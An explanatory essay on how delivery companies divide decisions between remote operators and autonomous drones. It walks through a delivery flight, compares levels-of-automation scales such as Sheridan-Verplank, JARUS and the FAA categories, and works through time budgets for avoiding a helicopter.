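# How much control people and autonomous drones should each hold in delivery operations

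## A delivery flight and the points where a person can step in

A delivery drone is a small uncrewed aircraft that carries a parcel, usually under ten pounds (4.5 kg), from a shop or warehouse to a customer. An onboard computer keeps it level, follows the route and runs the drop-off. The operator, who controls or supervises the drone, often sits in an office many miles away and cannot see it directly. Aviation rules call this flying beyond visual line of sight, or BVLOS, and home delivery on any significant scale depends on it.

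A delivery flight involves perhaps a dozen decisions, from taking the order to releasing the parcel. The right division of control between the operator and the drone can differ for each one, so a delivery company cannot settle it once for the whole trip. The drone might avoid a helicopter on its own but still need approval to take off.

Most of these arrangements are forms of supervisory control, in which a person gives a computer goals at intervals and gets information back, while the computer runs the inner loop of sensing and correcting. Chancey and Politowicz (2024), in *NASA Study*, take this definition from the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The operator could have about six kinds of command. Approving lets a planned action go ahead. Holding keeps the drone on the ground or hovering in place. Rerouting changes its path, returning sends it back to base with the parcel still on board, and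 landing puts it down somewhere safe nearby. Steering by hand is the only command that brings the operator into the inner loop.

### One delivery from order to landing

*A Cognitive Walkthrough of Multiple Drone Delivery Operations*, by Smith, Sadler and colleagues, describes a delivery scenario that researchers at NASA and Uber designed in 2020. One operator in San Diego watches nine drones carrying restaurant food, each on a preprogrammed trip of about 20 minutes below 400 feet. One screen has a timeline showing each drone's progress, battery and system health, and whether it is keeping to its plan, with a corner for abnormal events. The other has a moving map showing the routes, the restaurant, the customers and the drones' base. No drones flew in the study; ten people with flying experience went through the scenarios on slides and gave their opinions.

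The trip begins with an order, and software can decide whether to accept it. Amazon's customers see the drone option only if their address is eligible, and the item generally has to weigh five pounds or less and fit in a large shoebox (Greenawalt, 2026, *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*). The drone has nothing to sense yet, and the operator doesn't need to see the order. The useful command would be one that covers many orders, such as a hold on all deliveries in an area where a storm is coming.

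The next decision is whether to fly or wait. In the low-altitude traffic system that the NASA design assumes, no air traffic controller directs the drones. The delivery company submits a plan that reserves a block of airspace for a period of time, and a network of service suppliers checks it against other companies' plans and any closed airspace. The drone reports its battery level and the state of its equipment, and outside data services supply the weather. The operator sees the route and could approve it, hold the flight or change the path. But the ten experts repeatedly asked for weather and terrain data that they felt the screens lacked. Without those data, an operator's approval would add little to the software's check.

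The drone then launches, often empty. *Wing Drone Delivery* (Raju, 2026) lists six steps for the company Wing, with takeoff before loading because the drone flies out to collect the parcel. At launch, the drone's onboard monitoring checks for faults, and the operator can approve or hold the flight. At the pick-up point for Zipline, another delivery company, shop staff load a pod that hangs from the drone on a line. If they close the lid badly, a red light flashes and the motor strains, as a reporter learned at a demonstration described in Scientific American's *Drone delivery has reached America’s backyards*. A shop worker can therefore delay a flight without being its operator.

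During cruise, the drone tracks its position, speed, height and battery, and the operator mostly watches symbols move across a map. The NASA scenarios include two problems in this phase. In one, a battery fails and the drone switches to a spare by itself, so the operator learns of the failure but doesn't have to make the switch. In the other, the authorities close airspace that four of the nine drones are about to use, and the operator has to reroute each one, move a point on its path or send it home. The experts thought the closure was more likely, but that the battery failure would be worse if nobody dealt with it, since the drone could fall on someone. When both happened together, eight of the ten experts said the situation needed immediate action.

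The switch to the spare battery is a contingency action, a fallback that the drone carries out after a fault or hazard. The drone can also hold, return or land as a contingency action, without an order from anyone. It must be able to do this because every command travels over the command link, the radio or network connection that carries orders to the drone and its status back. If the link fails, the operator can no longer stop or redirect the drone. Even a designer who wants people to decide as much as possible must therefore program the drone to respond to a lost link.

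An operator has even less time to react to other aircraft. Drones find and avoid them using sensors and software called detect and avoid. Wing's drones pick up ADS-B, a radio signal by which many aircraft broadcast their position. The drones cruise at 104 km/h, so one that is a kilometre from a helicopter coming the other way at 200 km/h would meet it in about 12 seconds. An operator could in principle spot the helicopter on the map and order a turn, and the NASA experts did ask for more details of nearby traffic. Amazon leaves the choice to the drone. Greenawalt writes that its system lets drones "independently monitor airspace and make real-time safety decisions".

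At the customer's address, the drone has to find a clear spot and decide whether to go down to it. Zipline's drone stays about 300 feet up and lowers a pod that has small propellers of its own. Two infrared cameras on the pod judge depth, and a colour camera looks for the target. One of the company's engineers told Scientific American that the system can tell flat concrete from a flat swimming pool. The NASA screens gave the operator a position on a map, which would not show that a dog had run under the pod. For a person to approve the drop, the company has to send pictures from every house and allow time to look at them.

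Releasing the parcel is the first step that no later command can undo. Until then, the operator can hold the drone in the air or send the parcel home. To release a parcel, Zipline's pod opens its doors and the goods fall about an inch.

On the way back, the drone faces the same decisions as during the cruise, but with less battery to spare. It must estimate whether its charge will last and choose where to land. The operator, who sees the charge and the planned arrival, could send it to another base. Zipline's drones can return to a different dock from the one they left, and instead of landing, they fly in under a raised dock and rise into it. For emergencies, the NASA experts wanted two commands that were missing from the design, one to stop and hover and one to land at once.

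Operators rarely steer the drone by hand during a delivery flight. Doing so would require live video, a fast link and an operator with no other drones to look after. When Wing introduced its remote operations centres, it asked readers to give up the image of a drone pilot standing outdoors with joysticks.

### Watching several drones at once

An operator who steps in only occasionally must know when to do so, which requires what researchers call situation awareness. Chancey and Politowicz use engineer Mica Endsley's standard three-level account of it: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A person can manage the first and fail at the others. In the airspace closure, the operator must notice that four routes cross the closed area, understand that one of those drones has too little battery for a detour, and foresee which drone will reach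 the boundary first.

An operator's workload can be too high or too low. The NASA experts worried about overload when several things go wrong together, and about boredom and complacency when nothing goes wrong. They judged the workload in the nine-drone scenarios reasonable, but Smith and colleagues recognise that this is weak evidence, because the experts saw each step at a leisurely pace and never had to carry it out.

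Engineers write 1:N for one operator who supervises N drones. The NASA scenario was 1:9, and some companies already hold approvals for far more. With m:N, a team of m operators shares N drones, so one operator can hand over part of a fleet while dealing with an emergency. In either case, an operator cannot follow every flight closely and mostly handles exceptions, which are events that a drone passes to a person because its normal program does not resolve them.

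### Who flies, who decides and who answers

"Automated" and "autonomous" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Automation is a machine doing a task that a person could do, by rules or models set in advance. Autonomy is the freedom to choose and carry out an action without a person's approval. Suppose the drone's automated software detects the helicopter and works out that descending 100 feet would avoid it. If the software then displays the suggestion and waits for a person's approval, the drone has very little autonomy. If it descends at once, it has more, even though the calculation could be identical.

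Control in the everyday sense belongs to whatever is moving the aircraft, which during the descent is the flight computer. Authority is the power to make a decision take effect, including the power to overrule. An operator who can cancel the descent has authority over it even while the computer flies. An operator who can only watch has none. Responsibility, the duty to answer for the outcome, may fall on that operator all the same if the descending drone hits a power line. (How the law assigns that duty is a separate matter.)

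This last combination is the uncomfortable one. Chancey and Politowicz, citing earlier research, write that when a machine has the authority and a person has the responsibility, the person is left having to monitor the machine. One of the NASA experts, thinking about liability, said, "if I'm unable to affect the outcome, then I have no meaningful control".

The experts mostly wanted the automation to control speed, height and stability, offer options, and act by itself when the operator could not. They wanted the operator to approve, refuse or override its actions, with the final say over every drone. This division is sensible, and pilots might be expected to favour it. But it doesn't resolve the helicopter case, because an operator with 12 seconds to act and eight other drones to watch can make little use of the final say.

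### Three services in 2026

Wing, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, flies a 5.3 kg drone that carries about one kilogram up to 10 km and lowers it on a tether. Its software plans the flights, exchanges plans with other drone companies and adjusts paths to keep the drones apart, with no manual coordination. Wing's pilots oversee many simultaneous flights across whole service areas. Raju reported over 800,000 commercial deliveries in May 2026, but that figure was probably already out of date, because Wing put the total at well over one million a month later. Wing's main US partner, Walmart (2026), also announced a million drone deliveries in May, but that total includes other companies' flights.

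Zipline began by delivering medical supplies in Rwanda and Ghana. Its older drones are small fixed-wing planes that drop parcels by parachute up to 72 miles away. Its newer drone hovers and covers a 10-mile radius around its docks. In May 2026, Zipline (2026) reported more than 2.3 million deliveries worldwide and a rate of about 3,000 a day. It manages all its US flights from two remote centres. *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.5 billion in November, as Walmart added 300 drone sites.

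Amazon's Prime Air was flying from 11 US sites in August 2026. Greenawalt reports thousands of deliveries a day and hundreds of thousands since January, and says Amazon plans to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year. Scientific American's September issue gives a total of only about 16,000 Amazon deliveries since 2022. The two counts cannot both be current. The magazine's looks out of date, though the higher one is Amazon's own. The industry as a whole is still at an early stage. The US Federal Aviation Administration had certificated seven drone companies as air carriers by the end of 2025, according to its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026).

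### Why companies want fewer human actions, and why others want a person there

Cost is the clearest reason not to give each drone its own pilot. Smith and colleagues expect the traditional crew of one or two pilots per aircraft to become an untenable bottleneck because pilots are expensive to train and qualify. Chen reports in *Uber aims for 1 million daily drone deliveries with Zipline partnership* (2026) that Uber and Zipline are aiming for a million deliveries a day. At 20 minutes a flight, one operator per drone would mean about 333,000 hours of work a day, or more than 41,000 eight-hour shifts. One minute of attention per flight would still fill about 2,000 shifts, and a ten-second approval of each drop would fill nearly 350. Zipline has therefore asked regulators for flexibility on human roles and supervision, and for approvals that allow m:N operations, in which m operators supervise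 N drones.

The FAA's *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations* (2025) calls it a central tenet of aviation that every pilot must see and avoid other aircraft. The main US rule for small drones kept that tenet, so a company needs a waiver to fly BVLOS under it. The agency also bases the strictness of its rules on the public's exposure to risk and on what society expects. People under a flight path did not order the parcel, and they may reasonably want someone to be able to stop a drone when something happens that it wasn't programmed to handle. But the FAA also accepts that small aircraft with nobody on board pose less danger than airliners, and its 2026 strategy describes automation as a way to reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions.

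Zipline reports no injuries or deaths in over 2.3 million flights, which is impressive even as a company's own count. This record does not settle the matter, because operators were watching those flights and the total does not show how often they stepped in or what would have happened if they hadn't.

A person in the control room does not make up for every weakness of the machine either. ADS-B cannot reveal an aircraft that does not broadcast, and an operator whose map relies on the same signals will miss it too. Ryan reports in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) that Part 108, the proposed US rule for routine BVLOS flights, would make such aircraft give way to drones in some places. Their pilots would then have to spot a small drone by eye.

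## Scales for dividing tasks between operator and drone

People and drones have different weaknesses, so a designer might give each task to whichever does it better. The best-known guide to doing this predates the first delivery drones by about sixty years. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (1951), Paul Fitts, a psychologist at Ohio State University, and nine colleagues asked what people and machines should each do in a future air traffic control system. They answered with a list of what each did better at the time.

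*Human-Autonomy Integration*, Shively's 2015 set of NASA slides, reprints the list. People were better at detecting small amounts of light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information and recalling the right parts, reasoning from particular cases, and using judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive tasks, briefly storing and then erasing information, calculating, reasoning from rules, and doing many things at once.

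On a delivery flight, the list by Fitts and his colleagues would assign steering and battery calculations to the drone, and leave the operator to deal with a street party that has spread under the drop point. This is a sensible starting point, but parts of the list are out of date. Computers now have better memory than people, and Zipline's pod uses its cameras to judge depth and look for the target without human help. Fitts and his colleagues partly expected such changes, and warned that they could not foresee what machines people would build.

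In his foreword to the 1951 report, the psychologist Morris Viteles also mentions the idea that men are "extremely poor monitors of machines" and that machines should do most of the monitoring. He expected readers to dispute this and thought research could settle it. The idea is awkward for delivery companies because an operator with nine drones does little except monitor them.

A company that automates every task on the machine's side of the list can follow what Shively calls the "leftover" principle, in which a person gets whatever the engineers could not automate. Those tasks may not add up to a job that anyone can do well. An operator might have nothing to do for 19 minutes of a 20-minute flight and then have ten seconds to judge a landing spot.

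In the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018), the engineer Mary Cummings ranks tasks by whether they call for skills, rules, knowledge or expertise. Her ranking depends less on the machines of any one decade. Engineers can automate skills, such as holding a drone steady in a breeze, fairly easily if the sensors are good. Automation gets harder towards the expertise end, especially when the situation is uncertain. Deciding whether an unfamiliar object in a garden is dangerous, for example, may take expertise.

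### Ten levels of control

Fitts's list has another limitation, which is that it gives each task wholly to a person or wholly to a machine. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, described the ground in between. They were working on underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. In Sheridan's laboratory at MIT, a student was programming such an arm to unscrew a nut and put it in a box, and the operator could take over at any moment by pulling on the control stick. Sheridan and Verplank arranged the possible relationships between person and computer into ten levels:

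1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person can ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in plenty of time to stop it.
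7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

The airspace closure in the NASA scenario forces four of the nine drones to change course. At level 3, the screen would show several detours for each drone and mark the best one. At level 5, it would show one detour per drone, and the operator would have to approve each one. At level 6, all four drones would turn unless the operator stopped them. At level 7, they would turn and the operator would find out afterwards.

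Moving from level 5 to level 6 reverses what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy with a battery failure, a drone at level 5 gets no answer and keeps heading for the closed airspace, unless its program has some other fallback, while a drone at level 6 turns. Level 6 is therefore better when acting is nearly always safer than not acting, and level 5 is better when the action could itself do harm, as releasing a parcel could.

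From level 7 to level 9, the person's control over the action stays the same and only the drone's reporting changes. An operator who may have to step in later needs to know what the drone has done, but the scale mixes reporting with the separate matter of who has authority over the action.

Other authors have reworked the scale, so the same level number can mean different things in different versions. In Shively's eight-level version, the computer does everything autonomously at level 8, whereas on the original scale a computer at level 8 still reports to anyone who asks.

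### Rating four functions separately

Sheridan and Verplank's levels mostly cover choosing an action and carrying it out. They leave out how the computer received the information about the closed airspace, and who worked out which routes cross it. In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each function can have its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic.

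Suppose one company's pod photographs a garden and software marks the flat, empty patches. The operator picks one, and the pod descends to it. Gathering information, analysing it and acting are automatic, and only the choice is manual. Another company might have the operator check the pictures for people and animals, then let the software pick the patch. Both companies could truthfully say they keep a human in the loop, but their operators would do different work and make different mistakes.

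Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to consider first how automation affects the person, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. The three researchers were fairly comfortable with high levels of automation for gathering and analysing information, but more cautious about automating decisions when a mistake could be serious.

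Mica Endsley and David Kaber had already split tasks in a similar way in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They were interested in intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved, and they ran experiments to test how these levels affect operators' performance.

The four functions overlap, and Parasuraman and his co-authors acknowledged that their model was a simplification. For example, an operator may nominally choose where a drone lands, but software that offers only three spots has already made most of the decision by rejecting the rest of the garden. If it missed a better spot behind a hedge, the operator will never choose that one.

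### The JARUS levels for drones

Aviation regulators have a scale of their own for drones. JARUS, the Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems, brings together aviation authorities from many countries. Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues (2023), in *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations*, designed its scale to assess automation function by function. (UAS, for uncrewed aircraft systems, is the regulators' term for drones and their equipment.) They also considered what the manufacturer, delivery company, pilot, service providers and regulators would each have to do at every level. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates the six levels with the control of airspeed:

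| Level | Name | Person and machine | Airspeed as an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | The person does the task without support | The pilot works the throttle with no measure of airspeed |
| 1 | Assisted operation | The person does the task, and the machine provides information | The pilot works the throttle and sees the airspeed and its limits |
| 2 | Task reduction | The person leads, and the machine does part of the task | The pilot commands an airspeed, and the machine works the throttle |
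| 3 | Supervised automation | The machine does the task while the person watches and can intervene | The machine sets the airspeed under the pilot's supervision |
| 4 | Manage by exception | The machine does the task and alerts the person to problems | The machine sets the airspeed and alerts the pilot if it breaks a preset limit |
| 5 | Full automation | The machine does the task, and the person cannot intervene in real time | Nobody monitors or changes the airspeed during the flight |

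A rating applies only within the function's operational design domain, the conditions engineers designed it for. For example, a drone might choose its own landing spots at level 3 on dry lawns in daylight but be unfit to do so in snow.

At levels 3, 4 and 5, the machine does the whole task, and the levels differ in what a person has to do in the meantime. Supervised automation requires someone to watch continuously, with enough information to step in. An operator might manage that for one function of one drone, but could not realistically do it for several functions on each of nine drones.

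Under management by exception, nobody has to watch in real time, but someone must be able to intervene when an alert comes. This makes it practical for one operator to supervise many drones, but it relies on each drone to detect its own problems. If the pod misclassifies a swimming pool as concrete, it will not raise an alert, and at level 4 there may be nobody looking at the image.

At level 5, a person can plan the flight beforehand and review the outcome, but cannot change the function while it is running, at least without special authorisation. Sometimes this is because there is too little time, as a drone with 12 seconds to avoid a helicopter may not be able to wait for a person. In other cases the designers deliberately prevent people from intervening, and some rules would forbid manual control altogether. Because level 5 describes people's power to intervene, it does not necessarily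 require a sophisticated drone. According to EU Drone Port, such operations will probably need either advanced technology or strict limits on where and when the function runs. A simple drone that shuttles along one empty corridor could qualify.

*The Challenges of Building Truly Robust Robotic Autonomy*, by Kumar, Derenick and colleagues, defines "level 5" differently. In 2024 it proposed a scale for the drone maker Exyn Technologies, modelled on the car industry's self-driving levels. The scale gives one number to the whole drone. To reach level 5, the drone must be able to fly in any environment without needing help, though the operator may still ask it to disengage. The drone in the corridor would not reach level 5 on this scale, and a drone that did might not be at level 5 for JARUS.

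### Where the industry stands

In February 2025, a NASA-sponsored working group on small drones reported that the industry was between levels 2 and 3 on the JARUS scale and hoped to reach level 4 soon (Scheff, Sadler and colleagues, 2025, *Personnel Selection, Roles, and Training for sUAS*). Level 5 was further away, and some people in the industry felt that regulations were holding them back. Scheff, Sadler and their colleagues came from NASA, the FAA, the US military, universities and drone companies, so the judgement reflects a fair range of experience.

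But it is a judgement, not based on ratings of individual functions, and it covers police and fire departments as well as delivery companies. It is also hard to reconcile with the most automated delivery fleets. Scheff and colleagues themselves report that Wing had one operator for every 16 drones. Nobody can continuously supervise every function of 16 drones, so some of those functions were presumably already at level 4. EU Drone Port also gives a surveillance drone that works from a box as an example of level 4.

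A later view from the same community is vaguer. Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025) reports a July meeting at which Andrew Hately of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, discussed delivery and inspection flights. He said European rules require a pilot or operator in command because operations are not yet completely autonomous. His statement is consistent with almost any mixture of levels below full automation. The February judgement is now nearly two years old, and an industry-wide average is a poor guide to any particular drone.

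Levels of this kind also leave out how hard the flight is. ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tries to include this by scoring the complexity of the mission and the difficulty of the environment alongside the vehicle's independence from people. A drone that needs no help over farmland has achieved less than one that needs no help among balconies and washing lines. Kumar and colleagues faced the same problem, noting that a robot can seem highly autonomous if the test environment suits its sensors. They split their own level 4 into three grades, according to how well the drone interprets obstacles. ALFUS gives a fuller picture, but it requires more measurements, and people will still be tempted to combine its scores into one.

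### One flight, five ratings

A single number can be misleading even when everyone agrees on the scale. Suppose a company designs a delivery flight as follows. The operator first checks the forecast and decides whether to cancel the flight. The drone then follows its route by itself and alerts the operator if it strays from its reserved airspace. It also avoids other aircraft by itself, and the operator cannot cancel the manoeuvre. At the customer's house, the drone chooses a landing spot for the parcel while the operator watches the video and can stop it. It then waits for the operator's approval before releasing the parcel.

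| Task | Gathers information | Analyses it | Chooses | Acts | JARUS level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Drone | Drone | Drone | Drone | 4 |
| Traffic avoidance | Drone | Drone | Drone | Drone | 5 |
| Landing-spot choice | Drone | Drone, with operator watching | Drone, unless operator stops it | Drone | 3 |
| Package release | Drone | Drone and operator | Operator | Drone | 2 |
| Weather cancellation | Weather service | Operator | Operator | Operator | 1 |

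The average is level 3, or supervised automation, but only the choice of landing spot is at that level. Someone told this was a level 3 drone would expect an operator to be watching for helicopters and able to step in, and might also expect the software to call off the flight in a thunderstorm. Both expectations would be wrong, and the first could be dangerous.

Quoting only the highest or lowest rating would also be misleading. Level 5 would leave out the operator's approval of the release, and level 1 would understate what the drone does on its own. Averaging the levels makes little sense because they are ranks. Moving from level 1 to level 2 saves the operator some work, but moving from level 4 to level 5 removes the operator's power to intervene.

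The four-function model shows who does the work but not who can overrule the drone, so a designer has to record that separately. In the table, navigation and traffic avoidance look identical across the four functions because the drone does everything in both. Only the JARUS column shows that the operator can change the route but not the avoidance manoeuvre.

Ratings can also change during a flight. If the command link fails, any task the drone continues is effectively at level 5. The drone can keep navigating, but it has to take the parcel home because it cannot get approval to release it. It also should not choose a landing spot at the customer's house, since the company considered that safe only with someone watching.

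The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) starts from the same idea, that designers automate specific tasks rather than whole aircraft. The agency considers broad terms such as "autonomous aircraft" unhelpful for deciding what to require. It puts each task into one of four categories. Assistive automation helps the pilot do the task. Supervised automation does the task itself, but the pilot must monitor it and be able to take over. Alternative automation needs no supervision while running, though the pilot can still do the task and may have to in some conditions. Autonomous automation needs no supervision and gives the pilot no way to do the task.

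Of the tasks in the table, weather cancellation would be assistive, landing spot selection would be supervised, navigation would be alternative, and traffic avoidance would be autonomous. A task's category affects how reliable the system must be and what the pilot must know. Since nobody can correct an autonomous function, the FAA expects it to respond properly in all possible operating conditions, which makes it the most demanding kind to engineer.

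Package release fits the FAA's categories less well, because they depend on what the automation can do and whether a pilot must supervise it, with no separate place for permission. The drone can open its doors but may not do so without approval. Permission is a question of autonomy, and Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, warn against giving a group of robots more autonomy than its abilities justify, which leads to over-reliance, or less, which wastes those abilities. A company that requires approval for every release accepts some waste because it does not yet trust the drone's perception of the garden, or because it wants a person to answer for the decision.

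Weather cancellation also shows that people can keep authority without deciding on every flight. Scheff and colleagues describe a small team that watches the weather and closes areas to flying, and software that enforces the closures. The team's work then doesn't grow with the number of drones. Individual cancellations would be automatic, but people would still have set the limits. This could be called level 1 or level 4, depending on whether one is rating the policy or the flight.

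### The case against levels

Some researchers think levels are a poor design tool even when engineers apply them to one task at a time. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended in 2012 that the department abandon them. Its task force argued that levels draw attention to the computer, when designers should think about how the person and the computer will work together. It also pointed out that a system can be at several levels at once.

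At the National Academies workshop, Cummings said that her engineering students take the numbers literally. If someone tells them there is a level five, they respond, "I'm going to design to level five". A delivery company could make the same mistake by removing the operator's approval of the drop to give the drone a higher score, without asking whether the approval was preventing accidents.

Shively suggested another way to control delivery drones, in which operators would call "plays", as in American football, and the automation would work out the details. If a customer moved the delivery point, the operator would order the change and the drone would find a new route. A broader play could send the drone around an area of high winds. The operator could also nudge the drone 25 feet to the left before it dropped the package, or take physical control if something went wrong. Several drones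 could be under different kinds of control at once. Shively did not object to using levels to describe a system, but did not want them used to prescribe its design.

Coactive design, which Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues set out in 2014, starts from how the parties depend on each other. The designer breaks an activity into small tasks, then asks how well each party could do each one and whether another party could help. This can reveal useful ways to share a task that a designer would miss by asking only who should do it. To work together in these ways, each party must be able to observe what the other is doing, predict what it will do next, and direct it when necessary.

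When choosing a landing spot, the drone might reliably measure the slope of the ground but not reliably identify a grey shape on the grass. The operator could identify the shape from a photograph, but could not measure the slope from a map. The designer might therefore have the drone handle most gardens by itself and send the operator a photograph when it cannot identify something. The photograph would have the shape marked and a countdown to when the drone will leave without delivering. This is probably level 4 on the JARUS scale, but the level would not help the designer with the photograph, the marking or the countdown, which may decide whether the arrangement works.

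Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, argues that more automation need not mean less human control. In 2020 he proposed treating the two as separate dimensions, so that a system could be high on both. A modern camera, for example, sets its own focus and exposure, but the photographer decides what to shoot and can change the settings. According to MITRE, Earl Wiener had also used two dimensions in 1987, but his were how much monitoring and how much controlling a computer does. Wiener expected people to become fatigued if they did all the monitoring and controlling, and to become bored and complacent and lose skills if computers did it all.

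Shively's nudge is a good example of Shneiderman's claim that a design can score high on both human control and automation. The drone keeps itself level in the wind while the operator moves the drop away from a flower bed, and neither reduces the other's control. The claim is less convincing when their actions conflict. If the drone starts to descend to avoid a helicopter and the operator orders it to climb, only one can prevail, so the design cannot score high on both dimensions at that moment, even if it does for the rest of the flight.

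Endsley defended levels of automation in 2018, mainly by arguing that designers have to decide how much of each function to automate, whether or not they call the result a level. Experiments had also found that this decision affects people's performance and situation awareness. In her view, levels are one part of a larger design problem and were never meant to replace the design of good displays or good cooperation. Kaber, writing in the same exchange, conceded more to the critics. He thought that the existing scales rested on too many untested assumptions and that researchers needed better models of how people behave with automation. He wanted to improve on the scales and did not dismiss the research behind them.

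Endsley's main point also applies to Shneiderman's later proposal. For every action, the company has to specify what happens if the operator approves, refuses or doesn't respond. Levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale do this more clearly than Shneiderman's two dimensions or a list of dependencies. The critics are right that specifying these outcomes leaves most of the design unfinished. They are also right to object to a single number for a whole drone, which Endsley and Kaber's way of dividing tasks does not support either.

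Some of this stems from a disagreement about language. Shively wanted people and automation to be "collaborative teammates". The FAA tells designers to avoid words such as "teaming" and "assistant" because they can mislead people about what the system can do. An operator who thinks of the drone as a colleague may expect it to report anything odd about a garden, when it can report only what its software was built to detect. Coactive design does not really depend on the metaphor, since a designer can work out how the operator and the drone depend on each other while treating the drone as a machine.

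### A standard without levels

The critics' approach now has a published standard, ASTM International's *Standard Guide for Exercising a Contextual Framework for Increasingly Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2026). ASTM set up a committee on autonomy in aviation, which considered fixed levels like those for cars but chose a more flexible framework. Aptima describes the draft as it stood in July 2025, when the group hoped to publish it that autumn. The final guide appeared in July 2026.

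The guide gives engineers methods for analysing how an aircraft's functions move between a human pilot and the aircraft's systems. The methods can cover one function, such as keeping a drone inside a boundary, or a whole trip. Engineers first describe the system and its operating conditions, then examine the risks and safety benefits of the automation. The draft describes an "agent" as in, on, over or out of the loop. An operator who steers is in the loop, and one who watches the drone steer is on it. The draft also distinguishes "command authority" from "final authority", which could help to separate a drone's authority to order its own descent from an operator's authority to overrule that order.

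One purpose of the analysis is to check whether each agent's authority matches its responsibilities. At the July meeting, NASA's Andy Lacher said that only people and their organisations can be accountable. In the worked example, the drone has all the authority over traffic avoidance. If the company's manual makes the operator responsible for it, the analysis should reveal the mismatch. A level 5 rating alone would not, because it shows only that the operator cannot intervene.

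The guide is based on one pilot in command of one aircraft and does not explicitly cover m:N operations, so a delivery company whose operators share a fleet has to judge for itself how much of the guide applies. Following the guide does not demonstrate compliance with any regulation. ASTM International offers no guidance on which responsibilities a company should give to automation.

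## Choosing who makes a decision by time, information and cost

A company that follows ASTM's guide must still choose who makes each decision. It can base this choice on the time available, who has the better information, how serious each kind of mistake would be, and whether anyone could undo the action.

Time is the first factor to consider because it can rule out asking an operator. If the operator cannot answer before the deadline, people can control the outcome only by choosing in advance the rule the drone will follow.

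If both the drone and the operator have time to make the decision, the next consideration is which of them has better information, and that is not always the one with more data. A drone that is about to lower a parcel has live pictures of the garden. The operator may have only a still picture, but may also have just heard from the customer that her children are playing outside. Anything the drone sends is slightly out of date when it arrives, and so is the operator's reply.

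Whether a decision can be reversed affects both how much harm a mistake does and how much time is available. If a drone wrongly decides to wait at 300 feet, it wastes some battery, and the operator can tell it to continue a minute later. The wait also gives the operator time to look at the garden. The drone can therefore make that decision alone, even if it is often wrong. Releasing the parcel needs more care, because nobody can undo it.

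These considerations can conflict. Inagaki (2003) argues in *Adaptive Automation* that qualitative discussion cannot settle who should have authority, and that designers need experiments, simulations and mathematical models. Even simple arithmetic can show which numbers matter.

### A time budget for avoiding a helicopter

Suppose, for illustration, that a drone and a helicopter are closing on each other at 80 metres per second. The operator takes 4 seconds to notice the alert, 7 to understand the situation and 5 to choose and send a command, and the command link adds 2. The drone therefore starts its avoidance manoeuvre after 18 seconds and needs another 10 to get out of the way. If the drone acts alone, it starts after 1 second.

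| | Detection at 2 km | Detection at 4 km |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the aircraft meet | 25 s | 50 s |
| Time needed with the operator's approval | 28 s | 28 s |
| Time to spare with approval | 3 s too late | 22 s |
| Time needed if the drone acts alone | 11 s | 11 s |
| Time to spare if the drone acts alone | 14 s | 39 s |

The drone must act alone if detection happens at 2 km, but there is time for human approval at 4 km. Approval becomes possible at 2,240 metres, which is the closing speed multiplied by 28 seconds. A designer can make room for it with a better sensor or by reducing the time the operator needs. A display that cut the operator's 18 seconds to 14 would allow approval at 2 km with one second to spare.

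The times in the table are optimistic because they allow the drone to finish its escape just as the helicopter arrives. Aircraft are supposed to stay "well clear" of each other, which means much further apart. *A Review of Detect and Avoid Standards for Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Riedel, 2025) gives the boundary for small drones as a cylinder with a radius of 2,000 feet, extending 250 feet above and below. The helicopter would enter it nearly 8 seconds before reaching the drone. Detection at 2 km then leaves about 17 seconds, which is less than the operator's response time alone.

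Ten seconds may also be too short for the manoeuvre. ACAS sXu, a collision avoidance system for small drones, calls for a climb or descent of 500 feet per minute, according to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025). At that rate, a drone moves about 83 feet in 10 seconds and needs 30 seconds to move 250 feet. If both aircraft start at the same height and the drone can only climb or descend, approval and the manoeuvre together take 48 seconds. Even detection at 4 km is then too late, because the helicopter crosses the boundary 42 seconds later. Turning could be quicker, and ACAS sXu can combine a turn with a climb or descent.

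The 18 seconds for the operator is more realistic. *Multi-UAS HITL* (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018) timed 15 pilots flying one, three or five large drones at once in a NASA simulation. The pilots got one kind of alert about 55 seconds before a drone would no longer be well clear of other aircraft, and a more urgent kind at about 25 seconds. On average, they sent their first command 16 to 17 seconds after the earlier alert and 9 to 11 seconds after the urgent one. The 16 to 17 seconds includes asking air traffic control for approval, which a delivery operator would not need to do.

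When two drones had conflicts at once, the pilots took 28 to 30 seconds to help the one they did not have on screen. Such waits are a large part of what limits the size of a fleet. Despite the delays, the pilots were at fault in only three losses of separation, and slowness caused one of them.

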